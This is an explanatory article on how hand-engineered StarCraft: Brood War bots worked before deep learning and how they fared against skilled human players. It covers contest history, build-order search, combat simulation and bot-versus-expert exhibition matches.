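# Could StarCraft bots compete with skilled human players before deep learning?

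## What is StarCraft, and what counts as a skilled player?

StarCraft is a science-fiction computer war game that Blizzard Entertainment released in 1998. It is a real-time strategy (RTS) game, in which players gather resources, build bases and command armies at the same time, without taking turns. An expansion, Brood War, followed the same year, and South Korea built a professional scene around it. From about 2010, researchers and hobbyists wrote Brood War bots, which are programs that play the full game in place of a human. Before developers began using deep neural networks for the game, these bots used hand-written rules, search and simple statistics.

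Whether StarCraft bots could compete with skilled players depends a good deal on who counts as skilled. The bot author Jay Scott, in *StarCraft bots* (2015), thought that bots could beat average players, "but only once", because the loser had usually worked out a winning plan by the second game. Stronger players did not lose even the first game.

### One game, from the first worker to the last building

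Two players start in different places on a map, each with a few units and buildings. Workers carry minerals and a gas called Vespene back to the base, and the player uses them for more workers, new buildings, research and soldiers. Scott reduces the strategic problem to dividing resources among economy, technology and military force, since resources used for one are unavailable for the other two. The build order, the sequence in which a player constructs the first buildings and units, determines how resources are divided early in the game.

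Each player also picks one of three races. The Zerg, an insect-like race, produce cheap, weak units quickly and win by numbers. Protoss units are strong but expensive and slow to build. The Terrans, the human faction, fall between the two and are the most flexible. *A Survey of Real-Time Strategy Game AI Research and Competition in StarCraft* (Ontañón, Synnaeve and colleagues, 2013) describes the races as very well balanced despite these differences.

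The best-known opening gamble is the Zerg rush. A rush sacrifices economic growth to attack as early as possible. The Zerg player gives up early workers to build a spawning pool, which is needed to produce small, fast attackers called zerglings. The player then sends them across the map in the hope that the opponent has no defence yet. This works better on a small map, where the opponent has had less time to prepare. The opposite choice is to expand, which means building a second base near fresh resources. An expansion brings in more resources later, but at first it leaves the player with a smaller army and more ground to defend, and an opponent who notices can attack during that time.

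The fog of war limits each player's view to the area around their own units and buildings, so players send out scouts to find the enemy base and guess from its buildings what is coming. When armies meet, players control individual units from moment to moment, such as by pulling a damaged soldier back or concentrating fire on a weak target. This is called micromanagement. Players use the word macro for steady production and well-timed expansion. A match formally ends when one side has lost every building, but *A Review of Real-Time Strategy Game AI* (Robertson and Watson, 2014) notes that players often concede once they see they cannot win.

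Scott describes a 2015 game between two Korean former professionals that shows how these pieces connect at the top level. Mind, playing Terran, had divided his army into a home guard and a field force. A little after nine minutes, Zero's faster Zerg units slipped past the field force, beat the home guard and broke into the base. One group attacked the workers and soon died. The other held the ramp into the base and killed new soldiers as they left the barracks. The raid was worthwhile even though the attackers were bound to die, because it protected a new Zerg base in another corner of the map. Once that base was running, Zero overwhelmed Mind with greater numbers, and Mind surrendered.

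### What makes it harder for a program than chess

In StarCraft, both sides act at the same time, much of the map is hidden, and the game continues while a player decides what to do, whereas a chess program sees the whole board and takes turns with its opponent. StarCraft advances 24 frames a second, so a bot has about 42 milliseconds to act before the situation changes. Under the *Tournament Rules* (2025) of the main yearly bot contest, the AIIDE StarCraft AI Competition, a bot forfeits the game if 320 of its frames take longer than 55 milliseconds, ten take longer than a second, or one takes longer than ten seconds.

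StarCraft also has far more possible moves and positions than chess. A chess player has about 35 possible moves in a given position, and a game lasts about 80 moves. Ontañón and colleagues estimated the same quantities for StarCraft. A player typically controls 50 to 200 units, and a program can give orders to all of them in the same frame. Conservatively assuming ten possible actions per unit, there are between 10⁵⁰ and 10²⁰⁰ combined choices per frame, and a 25-minute game has 36,000 frames. Counting only the locations of 400 units on a medium-sized map of 128 by 128 squares, there are about 10¹⁶⁸⁵ possible positions, compared with roughly 10⁵⁰ in chess and 10¹⁷⁰ in Go.

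The problem is somewhat less difficult than it looks from these figures, because most of the combinations differ only in small details, such as whether one soldier steps left or right. But there are still too many for programmers to simply reuse the standard method from chess, which looks ahead through a tree of moves and replies. Looking ahead was also hard because StarCraft's code is closed, so a bot cannot set up an arbitrary position inside the game and play it forward to see what would happen.

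Human players also have to deal with the fog of war and act in real time. They cope by thinking in larger pieces, such as "my army" or "the new base", and by inferring the opponent's intentions. Robertson and Watson attribute experienced players' advantage over the best bots of the time to abilities like these.

### BWAPI, and the two StarCrafts

Bots play the game through the Brood War Application Programming Interface (BWAPI), a free software library that appeared in 2009 and lets a program read the state of the game and issue orders as a player would. BWAPI's documentation calls it a third-party "hack" that violates the game's licence. Scott says the competitions can exist anyway because the game is old and Blizzard no longer tries to control unauthorised software for it.

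By default, the library tells a bot only what its side can currently see, so the bot loses track of enemy units that go back into the fog of war. The default settings also block mouse and keyboard input so that nobody can help the bot.

A bot can control the game much more easily than a person can. A human sees only one screenful of the map at a time, has to scroll to see the rest, and gives every order by mouse and keyboard. Brood War's controls are awkward even for the genre. *SC2 Players Guide to Broodwar*, by the forum user majesty.k)seRapH (2010), lists the handicaps for newcomers: a player can select at most twelve units at once and only one building at a time, new workers stand idle until the player sends them to mine, and large groups jam at narrow passages. A bot doesn't need to move a mouse or scroll the screen. It can order two hundred units separately in one frame, and BWAPI sets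 no human-like limit on its actions per minute (APM), the usual measure of how fast a player gives commands.

Bots still face a small delay because Brood War executes a command some frames after receiving it. In *Towards a good SC bot*, imp42 (2017) warned other programmers to plan for this. The AIIDE contest sets the delay to three frames, or about an eighth of a second.

The same guide also lists differences between Brood War and its 2010 successor, StarCraft II. In StarCraft II, workers start mining by themselves, and players can select many buildings and large armies together. The games share their races and basic ideas, but their units and controls differ, and a result in one does not carry over to the other. Nearly all bots before deep learning played Brood War, whereas AlphaStar, DeepMind's deep-learning program, played StarCraft II. Brood War's controls are harder for people to use,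 so a bot that bypasses them probably gains more there than it would in StarCraft II. Bot programmers stayed with Brood War partly because of licensing, and *2017 Starcraft AI Competition* (Churchill and Kelly, 2017) gave StarCraft II's licence terms as the reason for not using the newer game.

### A scale of human skill

Five skill levels are enough to sort the evidence. The letters in the last column are ranks on ICCup (International Cyber Cup), an online ladder for competitive Brood War players.

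| Level | Who belongs to it | ICCup rank |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | Someone still learning the rules and controls | none |
| Casual player | Someone who plays for fun, outside competitive ladders | usually none |
| Competitive amateur | Someone who practises and plays ranked games | D to C |
| Expert | A strong tournament player, usually without a professional career | B to A |
| Professional | Someone who plays, or has played, for a living | A− to A+ or higher |

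The boundaries between these groups are approximate. Ontañón and colleagues placed average amateurs between C+ and B, which reaches into the expert row, and professionals between A− and A+. Organisers of amateur events set the upper limit for amateurs a bit lower. For example, the 2014 tournament in Liquipedia's *Arcania Starleague* was for players from D− to C+. The ranks of experts and professionals overlap, so a career in the professional leagues is a better way to tell them apart.

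In the comments under the guide for StarCraft II players, most people who compared ICCup with Battle.net, Blizzard's own online service, thought that even ICCup's lower ranks, such as D, were above the level of casual players. One commenter estimated that a D player on ICCup would win more than half of their games on Battle.net, and a C− player about 90%. Another disagreed and put the average Battle.net player at around C−. These comments are boasts and impressions rather than measurements.

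ICCup ranks players by points, which they gain for wins and lose for defeats. The ranks run from E at the bottom through D, C, B and A, with plus and minus steps, to Olympic at the top. Everyone returns to D at the start of each season, so a player ranked D in the first week may be a B-level player who has only just started the season.

Points also depend on how much a person plays. Liquipedia's *2008 Razer TSL (Ladderstage)* gives the final table of a three-week qualifier on the ICCup server, in which Yayba had 9,878 points with 169 wins and 130 losses. NonY finished lower, on 9,409, with 95 wins and only 26 losses. Unless Yayba faced much stronger opponents, a rating that measured skill alone would hardly have ranked a 57% record above a 79% one. Points also rose quickly during a February 2011 ladder. Eight days in, GosuGamers' *The current progress in the ISL ladder stage* had the Hungarian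 player Sziky leading with 8,101 points, a B+. Liquipedia's *AoV iCCup StarLeague/Ladder* shows Sziky with 9,492 at the end, eight days later, and a gain of 1,391 points in that time is too large to be explained by improvement in skill.

Players disagreed about how much this mattered. In the forum thread *SC2 Point Inflation*, neobowman (2010) argued that an ICCup level was practically "set in stone" from season to season. Others replied that a C− was much harder to reach early in a season than late, and that two evenly matched D players who played only each other would both end up at A−. A third view was that the top ranks were less affected, because a loss there takes away far more points than a win adds.

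ICCup's ranking standards changed over the years. GosuGamers' *New ICCup Season, New Changes* reported that between two seasons the administrators added a rank below D− and raised the threshold for D− from 850 to 900 points. Players' activity also varied. In 2011, the 392 players on the February ladder played almost ten thousand games in eight days. A later season, covered in the Team Liquid report *ICCup Ladder Main Event*, took two months to pass that total with more than 1,000 players. Because points build up with games played, the same rank may indicate a stronger player in a season when people play less. An ICCup rank is therefore good evidence of a player's broad level (D or B, say) but poor evidence of finer differences, especially between ranks from different years.

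*StarCraft AI Competitions, Bots and Tournament Manager Software*, by Čertický, Churchill and colleagues, describes a ladder on which bots play only other bots and earn letter ranks modelled on ICCup's. A C on that ladder therefore doesn't show that a bot could hold a C among human players.

### Elo gaps

Elo ratings, which come from chess, give a finer measure. If one side wins a share *p* of its games against another, the gap between them is

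gap = 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

In an invented example, bot A wins 75 of 100 games against bot B, so p / (1 − p) is 3. The logarithm of 3 is about 0.477, which puts A 191 points ahead. If B is also 191 points ahead of bot C, then A is 382 points ahead of C. Applying the formula in reverse gives a prediction that A will win 90% of its games against C, even though the two have never played each other.

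That last step is convenient, but it works only if strength is a single quantity. In StarCraft, a bot with one good rush may easily beat an opponent that never scouts and lose every time to one that does. Also, if an expert beats a bot ten times out of ten, *p* is 1 and the formula returns infinity, so we can conclude only that the gap is large.

A rating depends on who else is playing, so it is a poor measure of progress unless the pool of opponents stays stable. In October 2026, the version of Scott's bot Steamhammer that picks its race at random had a lower Elo rating than the previous release, even though it played better, because its opponents had improved faster (Scott, 2026, *Steamhammer*). A bot that hasn't been updated for years can also gain points when weak newcomers arrive.

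### Two meanings of "before deep learning"

"Before deep learning" can mean the years up to early 2019, when DeepMind presented AlphaStar, and so include any bot that existed then. It can also mean hand-engineered bots from any year, which play using written rules, search and simple statistics, without deep neural networks.

The two differ because people kept writing such bots. MIT Technology Review's *An old-fashioned AI has won a StarCraft shootout* reported a win for older methods when deep learning already dominated AI research. Steamhammer, a descendant of the older UAlbertaBot, was still getting new hand-written features for the 2026 contest, and AIIDE's *Call for StarCraft AI Competition* (2026) still listed scripting, planning and optimization among the techniques it encouraged. If bots are counted by method, the record therefore extends well past 2019 and can show what the older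 approach achieved with more years of work.

Even the definition by method has become less clear. Scott suspects that Steamhammer's rivals improved suddenly in 2026 because their programmers had language models write parts of the bots. Such a bot may still play by explicit rules, with no neural network running during the game. But if a deep-learning system wrote those rules, the bot's results are weak evidence of what people could have achieved by hand.

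## How did bots play before deep learning?

Bot programmers used StarCraft's built-in AI, the computer opponent that comes with the game, as a baseline. *Applying Goal-Driven Autonomy to StarCraft* (Weber, Mateas and Jhala, 2010) reports that this AI picks one script for its race at the start of a match and follows it to the end. The Protoss AI either gathers zealots, the basic Protoss foot soldiers, for a timed attack or hurries to produce dark templar, which most units can't see. The Terran AI has a single script. The Zerg AI often opens with a "four-pool", the fastest rush in the game, in which the player builds a spawning pool with only the four workers present at the start. The AI attacks in waves that never retreat, so a player who holds off the first wave can build a stronger economy behind solid defences and then win.

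The built-in AI also has an advantage over people. Ontañón and colleagues explain that the computer opponents in most commercial strategy games see the whole map at all times. In a 2011 talk about the WarCraft and StarCraft series, Bob Fitch said the computer player sometimes pretends to scout so that people won't suspect this. Contest bots don't have this advantage, because the AIIDE rules enforce the fog of war.

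Even without that help, EISBot, Weber and his co-authors' Protoss bot, won 73% of 300 games against the built-in AI in 2010. It won 86% against the AI's Terran side, which always played the same way, but only 64% against its Protoss side, which timed its early attacks better. A research bot could thus usually beat the built-in AI, a much lower standard than beating a person who practises.

### From research games to a yearly contest

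Before BWAPI, researchers mostly worked with simpler games whose code they could open and change. In 2002 a group at the University of Alberta set out to create one for research, Open Real-Time Strategy (ORTS). *Real-Time Strategy Game Competitions* (Buro and Churchill, 2012) describes the four yearly ORTS contests from 2006 to 2009. Each had four or five categories, ranging from gathering resources and small battles to a full game with hidden information. Most entrants were academics, and all had to release their source code.

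Other researchers used Wargus, a free copy of the older game Warcraft II. *An Integrated Agent for Playing Real-Time Strategy Games* (McCoy and Mateas, 2008) describes a Wargus program with one component each for income, production, tactics, reconnaissance and strategy, which expert players treat as separate skills. McCoy and Mateas tested it against two scripted rushes on two maps, with 15 games for each combination. The program won 80% of its games against an early rush with basic soldiers. It won 53% against a later rush with knights, compared with 13% for the best earlier result against that rush.

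Other researchers had treated the knight rush as a very hard test, and some suspected it was the optimal strategy in Wargus. Expert players thought it fairly weak and would use it only against someone who didn't scout. The program also had perfect information about the map, so it didn't have to scout. Many of its defeats came from soldiers arriving at a battle a few at a time, a fault that StarCraft bots would share.

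Researchers quickly turned to StarCraft after BWAPI appeared in 2009. Ben Weber of the University of California, Santa Cruz, organised the first AIIDE competition the next year, with four separate tournaments. Two consisted only of battles, one was a simplified game without the fog of war, and the fourth was the complete game. MimicBot won the simplified game by copying its opponent's build order and gaining an economic advantage where it could, which works well when the whole map is visible.

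The University of Alberta ran the contest from 2011 and kept only the complete game. Its new rules also required entrants to submit their source code for publication. Churchill's *A History of Starcraft AI Competitions (and UAlbertaBot)* gives three reasons for this requirement. Newcomers could start from an existing bot instead of spending months on the basics. The organisers could check the code for cheating, since they could no longer watch thousands of games. And each year's bots should be at least as strong as the previous year's, because anyone could borrow what had worked.

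Programmers borrowed code from earlier bots. IceBot, which won in 2014, grew out of the code of a bot called AIUR, and LetaBot, which came third that year, was a version of the University of Alberta's UAlbertaBot adapted to play Terran. So the entrants in these contests weren't independent attempts, and a weakness in one design could turn up in several bots.

### Dividing the game among managers

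Nearly all the serious bots split the game into smaller jobs and gave each one to a separate piece of code, usually called a manager. A strategy manager chose what kind of army to build. Other managers assigned workers, produced units, placed buildings, sent scouts and ran battles. The Wargus program had a similar structure, and EISBot took its framework directly from that program.

*Incorporating Search Algorithms into RTS Game Agents* (Churchill and Buro, 2012) describes UAlbertaBot, which its creators modelled on a military chain of command. A "game commander" chooses where to attack and passes the location to the combat manager, which picks a squad and moves it there. When the squad comes within a set distance of the fighting, a micromanagement module gives each soldier its own orders. The economic side works the same way, with a production manager that decides what to build next and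 a building manager that gets it built.

This design lets a programmer replace one module without changing the rest. In 2010, every module of UAlbertaBot followed a hand-written script. In the 2011 version, a search algorithm replaced the script that planned construction, while the modules around it stayed the same.

The managers had to share processor time. The contest allowed 55 milliseconds per frame, and UAlbertaBot ran its routine jobs first, then gave the rest of that time to its search algorithms. A plan for the economy may cover several minutes of play, so the bot could spread that calculation over many frames and accept an answer a few seconds late. In a battle the same delay could get a unit killed, so combat calculations had to finish within the frame.

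Ontañón and colleagues compared the source code of seven bots. A bot's managers also have to share minerals and soldiers, and the designs differed more in how they handled this. In BTHAI, the first manager to request resources got them. BroodwarBotQ used a kind of auction, in which groups bid for units according to how useful the units would be and how much the task mattered. In AIUR, by contrast, a "spend manager" decided what the other managers should build based on the money available.

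Despite this variety, most of the seven bots followed an overall strategy scripted in advance, although their low-level code reacted to what was happening on the map. AIUR varied its play a little by drawing one of several "moods" at the start of a game, such as rush, defence or fast expansion, which influenced its build order and the timing of its attacks.

### Moving units in combat

Overmind, written by a large team at the University of California, Berkeley, won the complete-game competition in 2010. It played Zerg and relied on mutalisks, fast flying units that can shoot while moving with no penalty. Overmind steered them with potential fields.

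A potential field moves units as if forces were acting on them. *Multi-objective evolution for 3D RTS Micro* (2018) compares it to gravity, where the pull on an object depends on its distance from another. A programmer makes targets attract a unit and dangers repel it. The bot then adds up these effects at each nearby position and sends the unit to the one with the best total.

In an invented example, a mutalisk is hunting a worker near a missile turret. Each square scores 10 minus its distance from the worker, and any square within the turret's range loses another 6 points. A square three steps from the worker but inside the turret's range scores 10 − 3 − 6 = 1. A square five steps away and out of range scores 10 − 5 = 5, so the mutalisk flies there and waits. If the worker wanders away from the turret, the scores change and the mutalisk follows. Programmers don't have to write a rule for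 that situation, and the sums are quick enough to repeat constantly for every unit.

The method was already familiar from simpler games. In *A Multi-Agent Potential Field-Based Bot for a Full RTS Game Scenario*, Hagelbäck and Johansson had proposed using it to run an entire game, including the workers and buildings. Its main drawback is the tuning it requires, since every attraction and repulsion needs a number and the numbers affect one another. It also doesn't look ahead, so a unit stays put if all the squares around it score worse than its own, even when a far better target lies just beyond them.

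Human players stack their mutalisks on top of one another, which makes it hard for the enemy to pick out a damaged one. The Berkeley team behind Overmind noticed that some mutalisks in a stack don't fire, so the group does less damage than it could. As Expressive Intelligence Studio's *StarCraft AI Competition Results* (2010) explains, Overmind instead kept all its mutalisks moving constantly. Few people could give that many separate orders, so the tactic suited a program better than a person.

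Overmind protected its first expansion with zerglings and defensive structures until its mutalisks were ready. The mutalisks then circled the enemy base and picked off undefended units until the opponent was weak enough for a final attack. This beat every bot in the 2010 field, but programmers soon found that an early rush by any of the three races could kill Overmind before it had any mutalisks. The Overmind team also didn't want to publish its code, and it stayed out of the 2011 contest. In Groot's *Checking in with the DeepMind StarCraft II Team* (2018), Oriol Vinyals, who had worked on Overmind and later joined DeepMind's StarCraft II project, said that a bot made in the 2010 way knows one build order, or perhaps two or three, and an opponent can study them.

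Skynet, a Protoss bot by the British software engineer Andrew Smith, won in 2011 and 2012 with a more solid style of play. It chose from a small set of strategies according to the map and the enemy's race, built a medium or large army, and expanded before attacking. Its speciality was kiting, which means shooting at a slower or shorter-ranged enemy, stepping back while the weapon reloads, and shooting again. With this technique, a single dragoon, the Protoss ranged ground unit, could kill several zealots without letting them get close enough to strike.

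Kiting depends on exact timing. Churchill and Buro found that a dragoon can fire once every 23 frames and needs seven of those to complete the shot. It can move for the other 16 frames, or two thirds of a second, without delaying its next shot. If the bot orders the move before the shot is complete, the game cancels the shot. BWAPI doesn't report the frame in which the damage lands, so Churchill and Buro worked it out from the game's animation files. Even then, the units didn't always behave as calculated.

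### Searching for a build order

UAlbertaBot finished second to Skynet in 2011 by attacking very early with zealots. It computed its own build orders during the game, several dozen per match, while all the other bots in that year's contests followed hand-written rules.

*Build Order Optimization in StarCraft* (Churchill and Buro, 2011) defines the task as finding the sequence of actions that produces a given set of units and buildings in the shortest time. A *state* records what the player owns, what is under construction, how many resources are available and the current time. An *action* starts one new unit or building as soon as the player has the resources and buildings it requires, which leads to a new state. The *goal* is a list such as "four zealots". The program follows one sequence of actions to its end, then backs up and tries another, keeping the fastest complete plan it has found.

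There are too many sequences to try them all, so the program also calculates a *lower bound* for each state, meaning the rest of the plan can't take less time than this. If the time already used plus the lower bound is later than the finish of the best complete plan found so far, the program *prunes* the state, dropping it and everything after it, because none of those plans can be an improvement.

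In an example with invented, rounded numbers, a Terran player has 50 minerals, earns 5 more per second, and wants one marine, the basic Terran soldier. A marine costs 50 minerals and takes 15 seconds to train, but it needs a barracks, which costs 150 minerals and takes 60 seconds to build. The player can also build supply depots for 100 minerals each, which allow a larger army but aren't needed for one marine.

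1. The program first tries the barracks. The player has 150 minerals after 20 seconds, the barracks is ready at 80 seconds and the marine at 95. The best plan so far therefore takes 95 seconds.
2. It backs up and tries a depot first, which the player can afford after 10 seconds. Whatever happens next, a barracks and a marine still need 60 + 15 = 75 seconds, so this path can't finish before 85. That is earlier than 95, so the search continues.
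3. It tries a barracks after the depot. The player has to save up 150 minerals again, and the barracks can't begin until 40 seconds. As 40 + 75 is 115, the program drops this path.
4. It tries a second depot instead, which begins at 30 seconds. As 30 + 75 is 105, the program drops this path too, along with every longer plan that starts with two depots.

After looking at three states, the program has ruled out every plan that begins with a depot. This saves much more work in StarCraft, because the number of possible sequences multiplies with every step.

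Churchill and Buro used the larger of two lower bounds on the time needed to reach the goal. One adds up the building times of required things that must be built one after another, like the barracks and the marine above. The other is the time the current workers would need to gather all the resources for the goal. They also let a single action stand for several repetitions, such as building several zealots instead of one. This gives plans fewer steps and makes the search faster, but the program may miss the best plan.

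In a match, UAlbertaBot gave this search up to five seconds, spread over many frames. It made a new plan at the start of the game, when the old plan ran out, and whenever it lost a worker or a building. The search found the quickest way to get a set of units, but hand-written rules still chose which units to get.

UAlbertaBot won 79.4% of its 360 games at AIIDE 2011, though its developers acknowledged that this couldn't show how much the planner had contributed. The bot's results also depended heavily on the opponent. Each pair of bots played 30 games. Skynet won 26 against UAlbertaBot, and UAlbertaBot won 29 against AIUR, but AIUR won 19 against Skynet. By the Elo formula, the first two results correspond to rating gaps of about 325 and 585 points. Added together, these gaps predict that Skynet would beat AIUR in more than 99% of games, but it lost most of them. Among bots with one or two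 fixed plans, the winner often depended on which plans were matched against each other.

### Predicting who will win a fight

In 2011 UAlbertaBot had no good way of telling a winning attack from a hopeless one. Churchill writes that it waited until it had a certain number of zealots, then kept sending them to attack and never retreated. Ontañón and his co-authors, including Churchill, say it used a crude rule based on counting units. The 2012 version replaced this with SparCraft, a simplified model of StarCraft combat that runs inside the bot.

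SparCraft lets a bot simulate battles even though StarCraft's code is closed. The bot copies both sides' units into the simulator and plays out the fight. If its own side wins the simulation, the bot attacks or keeps attacking. If the enemy wins, it retreats toward its base, where new soldiers can join the group. The bot can repeat the simulation as the real battle develops, so it doesn't have to lose its whole army when an attack starts badly.

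The first version of SparCraft ignored some of StarCraft's rules about types of damage and armour. The 2013 bot used an improved version. It attacked as soon as it had one soldier and used SparCraft's predictions to decide when to retreat. UAlbertaBot won 84.49% of its games and took first place in that year's contest, ahead of Skynet on 72.77%, according to *StarCraft Bots and Competitions* by Churchill, Preuss and colleagues. The win was not all due to SparCraft, because its developers had also fixed a serious bug that sent all the bot's workers chasing enemy scouts, and had added a rush used only against Skynet. The predictions also cover only enemy units that the bot has seen, so reinforcements hidden in the fog of war can turn a predicted victory into a defeat.

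Churchill and Buro also tried a more ambitious approach, using combat models to search through possible moves and replies for each unit, much as a chess program does. In their 2012 experiment, they gave the search five milliseconds per frame and compared it with two simple scripts, one that always shoots the weakest enemy in range and one that always kites. Each method fought 200 battles per set-up against units controlled by the built-in AI. The scores count a draw as half a win.

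| Battle | Search | Shoot the weakest | Always kite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 vultures (fast, ranged) against 3 zealots | 81% | 0% | 99% |
| 2 dragoons against 6 zerglings | 65% | 0% | 94% |
| Dragoons and zealots, equal sides | 95% | 56% | 14% |
| Dragoons only, equal sides | 96% | 58% | 11% |

Each script failed badly in some battles. The search did reasonably well in all of them, although a script that only ran away still beat it where running away was the right idea. When the two researchers ran the same battles in their own simulator, the search won every time, so its losses in the real game came at least partly from differences between StarCraft and their model of it. They had not yet built the search into the full bot. Methods of this type at the time could handle battles of up to about eight units a side, but a player may command a hundred or more late in a game.

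### Reacting to surprises

Weber and his colleagues designed EISBot around a different problem, how a bot should notice that its plan no longer fits the game. In their method, goal-driven autonomy, the bot first detects a *discrepancy*, something its current plan didn't lead it to expect. It then forms an *explanation*, a guess at what the discrepancy means, and adopts a new *goal* to deal with it.

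Suppose EISBot is building ordinary ranged soldiers and its scout sees a lurker egg, a Zerg unit changing into a lurker, which can attack while hidden from normal sight. The first rule records a discrepancy because the enemy has a type of unit that hasn't appeared before. Another rule matches "lurker egg" with the explanation that the opponent is making hidden units. A third rule then sets the goal of building detectors, which can see hidden units, and the production code switches to a strategy that includes them.

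The same steps apply to a battle. If the bot counts the armies and finds the balance has shifted in its favour, it explains the change as "force advantage" and follows its rules to start an attack and an expansion at the same time. Weber and colleagues gave EISBot five kinds of discrepancy, seven explanations and four kinds of goal: change strategy, expand, attack and retreat.

This is more flexible than a fixed script, because the bot can change course at any moment. But a programmer still had to foresee each kind of surprise and write a response to it, and the bot didn't react to surprises the programmer hadn't foreseen. The responses were also crude. EISBot attacked by sending every soldier it had to the enemy base, and it couldn't attack two places at once. It came fifth at AIIDE 2011, winning 60.6% of its games. Bots in general still struggled to adapt quickly during a game, and people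 were good at exploiting this weakness.

### Choosing a strategy between games

Adapting between games was easier. From 2012, the AIIDE contest let bots save information about finished games and read it before later ones. A bot with several scripts could then record which ones worked against each opponent.

The difficulty is that a few games are poor evidence. If a bot always repeats the strategy with the best record, it may abandon a good one after an unlucky start. If it keeps testing all of them, it loses games with strategies that it already has reason to think are bad. UAlbertaBot balanced the two with a standard formula from statistics called UCB1, which gives each strategy a score:

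score = w / n + √(2 ln N / n)

Here *n* is the number of games in which the bot has used the strategy against this opponent, *w* is how many of those it won, and *N* is the number of games it has played against the opponent with any strategy. The first part is the win rate. The second is a bonus for lack of evidence, which is large when *n* is small. Before each game the bot picks the strategy with the highest score.

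In 2012 UAlbertaBot had three strategies: zealot, dragoon and dark templar rushes. Suppose its records after 30 games against one opponent are as follows (the numbers are invented).

| Strategy | Record | Win rate | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zealot rush | 14 wins in 20 games | 0.70 | 0.58 | 1.28 |
| Dragoon rush | 3 wins in 6 games | 0.50 | 1.06 | 1.56 |
| Dark templar rush | 1 win in 4 games | 0.25 | 1.30 | 1.55 |

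The zealot rush has by far the best record, but the bot picks the dragoon rush because six games are not enough to rule it out. If the bot loses, the dragoon rush's score falls to about 1.42, and the bot uses the dark templar rush, now at 1.56, in the next game. It goes back to the zealot rush only after more defeats have shrunk the bonuses of the other two rushes.

UAlbertaBot's win rate rose from about 60% at the beginning of the 2012 tournament to 68.6% at the end. The final figure includes the poor early games, so its win rate in the later rounds must have been higher than 68.6%. It still finished third, behind AIUR with 72.2%. According to Churchill, the dragoon and dark templar strategies were badly programmed, and the formula eventually settled on the zealot rush every time. Because the bot kept separate records for each of its nine opponents, it had to learn this separately against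 each one, and it lost games in the process. Churchill concludes that it would have come second if it had used the zealot rush in every game.

Another contest that year, at the Computational Intelligence and Games (CIG) conference, offers some support for this. UAlbertaBot used only the zealot rush, did no learning, and came second with 65.2%, ahead of AIUR on 60.4%. The comparison is imperfect because the maps were different and a technical problem hampered other bots' learning, which may have hurt AIUR.

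This kind of learning helps when the strategies are all sound and each works against different opponents. AIUR could choose from six strategies, called moods, and at AIIDE 2015 its win rate rose from 63% early on to 73% by the end. But a bot could only learn which of its existing scripts to use, so programmers still had to write better ones. Sometimes they also studied opponents themselves. Before the 2015 contest, UAlbertaBot's programmers ran several days of test games against older bots and prepared specific answers to some of them, such as anti-aircraft units for Ximp, which always built the large flying ships called carriers.

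### One rush against the field

The 2015 contest was the largest AIIDE tournament up to then, with 22 bots and 20,788 games. Entrants could draw on five years of published code and research, but ZZZKBot, by the software engineer Chris Coxe, used little of it. It opened every game with the four-pool rush, which the built-in Zerg opponent also often uses, and won 87.83% of the time.

That put ZZZKBot in second place, less than one percentage point behind tscmoo, which had nearly a dozen strategies and learned which to use against each opponent. Churchill calls the difference a statistical tie. Earlier in the year, ZZZKBot had won the CIG contest with a win rate of 81.03%.

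The rush worked because most of the other bots had no proper defence against such an early attack and lost within a few minutes. Their build-order planning and combat prediction made little difference in games that ended before they had an army. Good players know the four-pool well and usually win if they defend against it successfully, so ZZZKBot's record is better evidence that the other bots were vulnerable to early attacks than that ZZZKBot was strong.

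UAlbertaBot's result in the same tournament fits this reading. It won more than half of its games against every opponent, including ZZZKBot, but finished fourth with an overall win rate of 80.2%. It played a randomly assigned race each game, and against some of the weaker bots one of its three races didn't win, which limited it to about two wins in three against them. ZZZKBot finished higher because it beat weak opponents more reliably. A bot could therefore place high in a tournament by exploiting a common mistake, so its rank was a poor guide to how it would do against a person who didn't make that mistake.

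## What happened when the best bots played experts?

The organisers of the bot contests often arranged a public match between a leading bot and an expert or professional human player. From 2010 to 2017, the humans won every such match with a known result. The weakest of them was probably Oriol Vinyals, a former tournament player who had stopped practising, and the strongest was Song Byung-gu, a Korean professional and former world champion.

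| Year | Human | Level | Bots | Score (human first) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Oriol Vinyals | Expert, no longer competing | krasi0 | Human win, number of games unclear |
| 2011 | Oriol Vinyals | Expert, out of practice | Skynet | 2–0 |
| 2012 | Bakuryu | Expert, A− on ICCup | Skynet | 2–0 |
| 2015 | Djem5 | Expert, winner of several tournaments | tscmoo, ZZZKBot, UAlbertaBot | 3–0, 2–0, 2–0 |
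| 2017 | Song Byung-gu | Professional | MJ bot, ZZZKBot, tscmoo, CherryPi | 1–0 against each |

### Vinyals against krasi0 and Skynet

In October 2010, Vinyals, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, played at the first AIIDE contest under the name =DoGo=. He had competed in StarCraft at the 2001 World Cyber Games, an international video game tournament. Campbell reported in *Can a Machine Beat a Human at StarCraft?* that Vinyals struggled briefly and then won easily.

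Accounts of the match disagree about which bot Vinyals beat. The organisers at the Expressive Intelligence Studio called it the top-ranking bot of the competition, which would mean Overmind, the winner. Campbell called it only one of the top-ranking bots. But the recording the studio published shows Vinyals playing Protoss against krasi0, a Terran bot by Krasimir Krastev that came second. Krasi0 is also the more natural opponent, since Vinyals was on the team that wrote Overmind. The studio called this game the "initial match", so he may have played other bots.

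Krasi0 was a strong opponent for its time. According to Churchill, Overmind was the only bot in the contest that beat it. Krasi0 defended its base with bunkers, missile turrets and siege tanks, which are long-range artillery, and sent out an army once it had built a certain number of units.

Vinyals returned in 2011 for a best-of-three match against Skynet, that year's winner. He hadn't practised for a few years, and he picked his race at random. Both games took place on Python, a map with four possible starting positions.

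In the first game Vinyals played Zerg and expanded early, planning to build mutalisks from two bases. Skynet attacked with a few zealots, which Ontañón and colleagues describe as the best possible choice against that opening, and a lucky one. The zealots broke through his first defences and nearly won the game within minutes. Skynet then sent in more zealots one at a time instead of in a group, which gave Vinyals time to recover. When his mutalisks arrived, Skynet had too few anti-air defences, and he quickly destroyed its base.

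Vinyals played Terran in the second game and used siege tanks to hold off an early dragoon attack, which Skynet pressed even though it couldn't succeed. He then advanced with a small force of marines, tanks and medics, which heal soldiers but don't attack. His marines died first in the final battle. The dragoons then shot the medics, who no longer had anyone to heal, while the tanks kept firing, and Vinyals won.

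In comments that Buro and Churchill published, he rated Skynet's production as good and its unit control as generally good, but criticised its strategic decisions and lack of scouting. Of the public games with a written account, the first was the closest a bot came to beating an expert.

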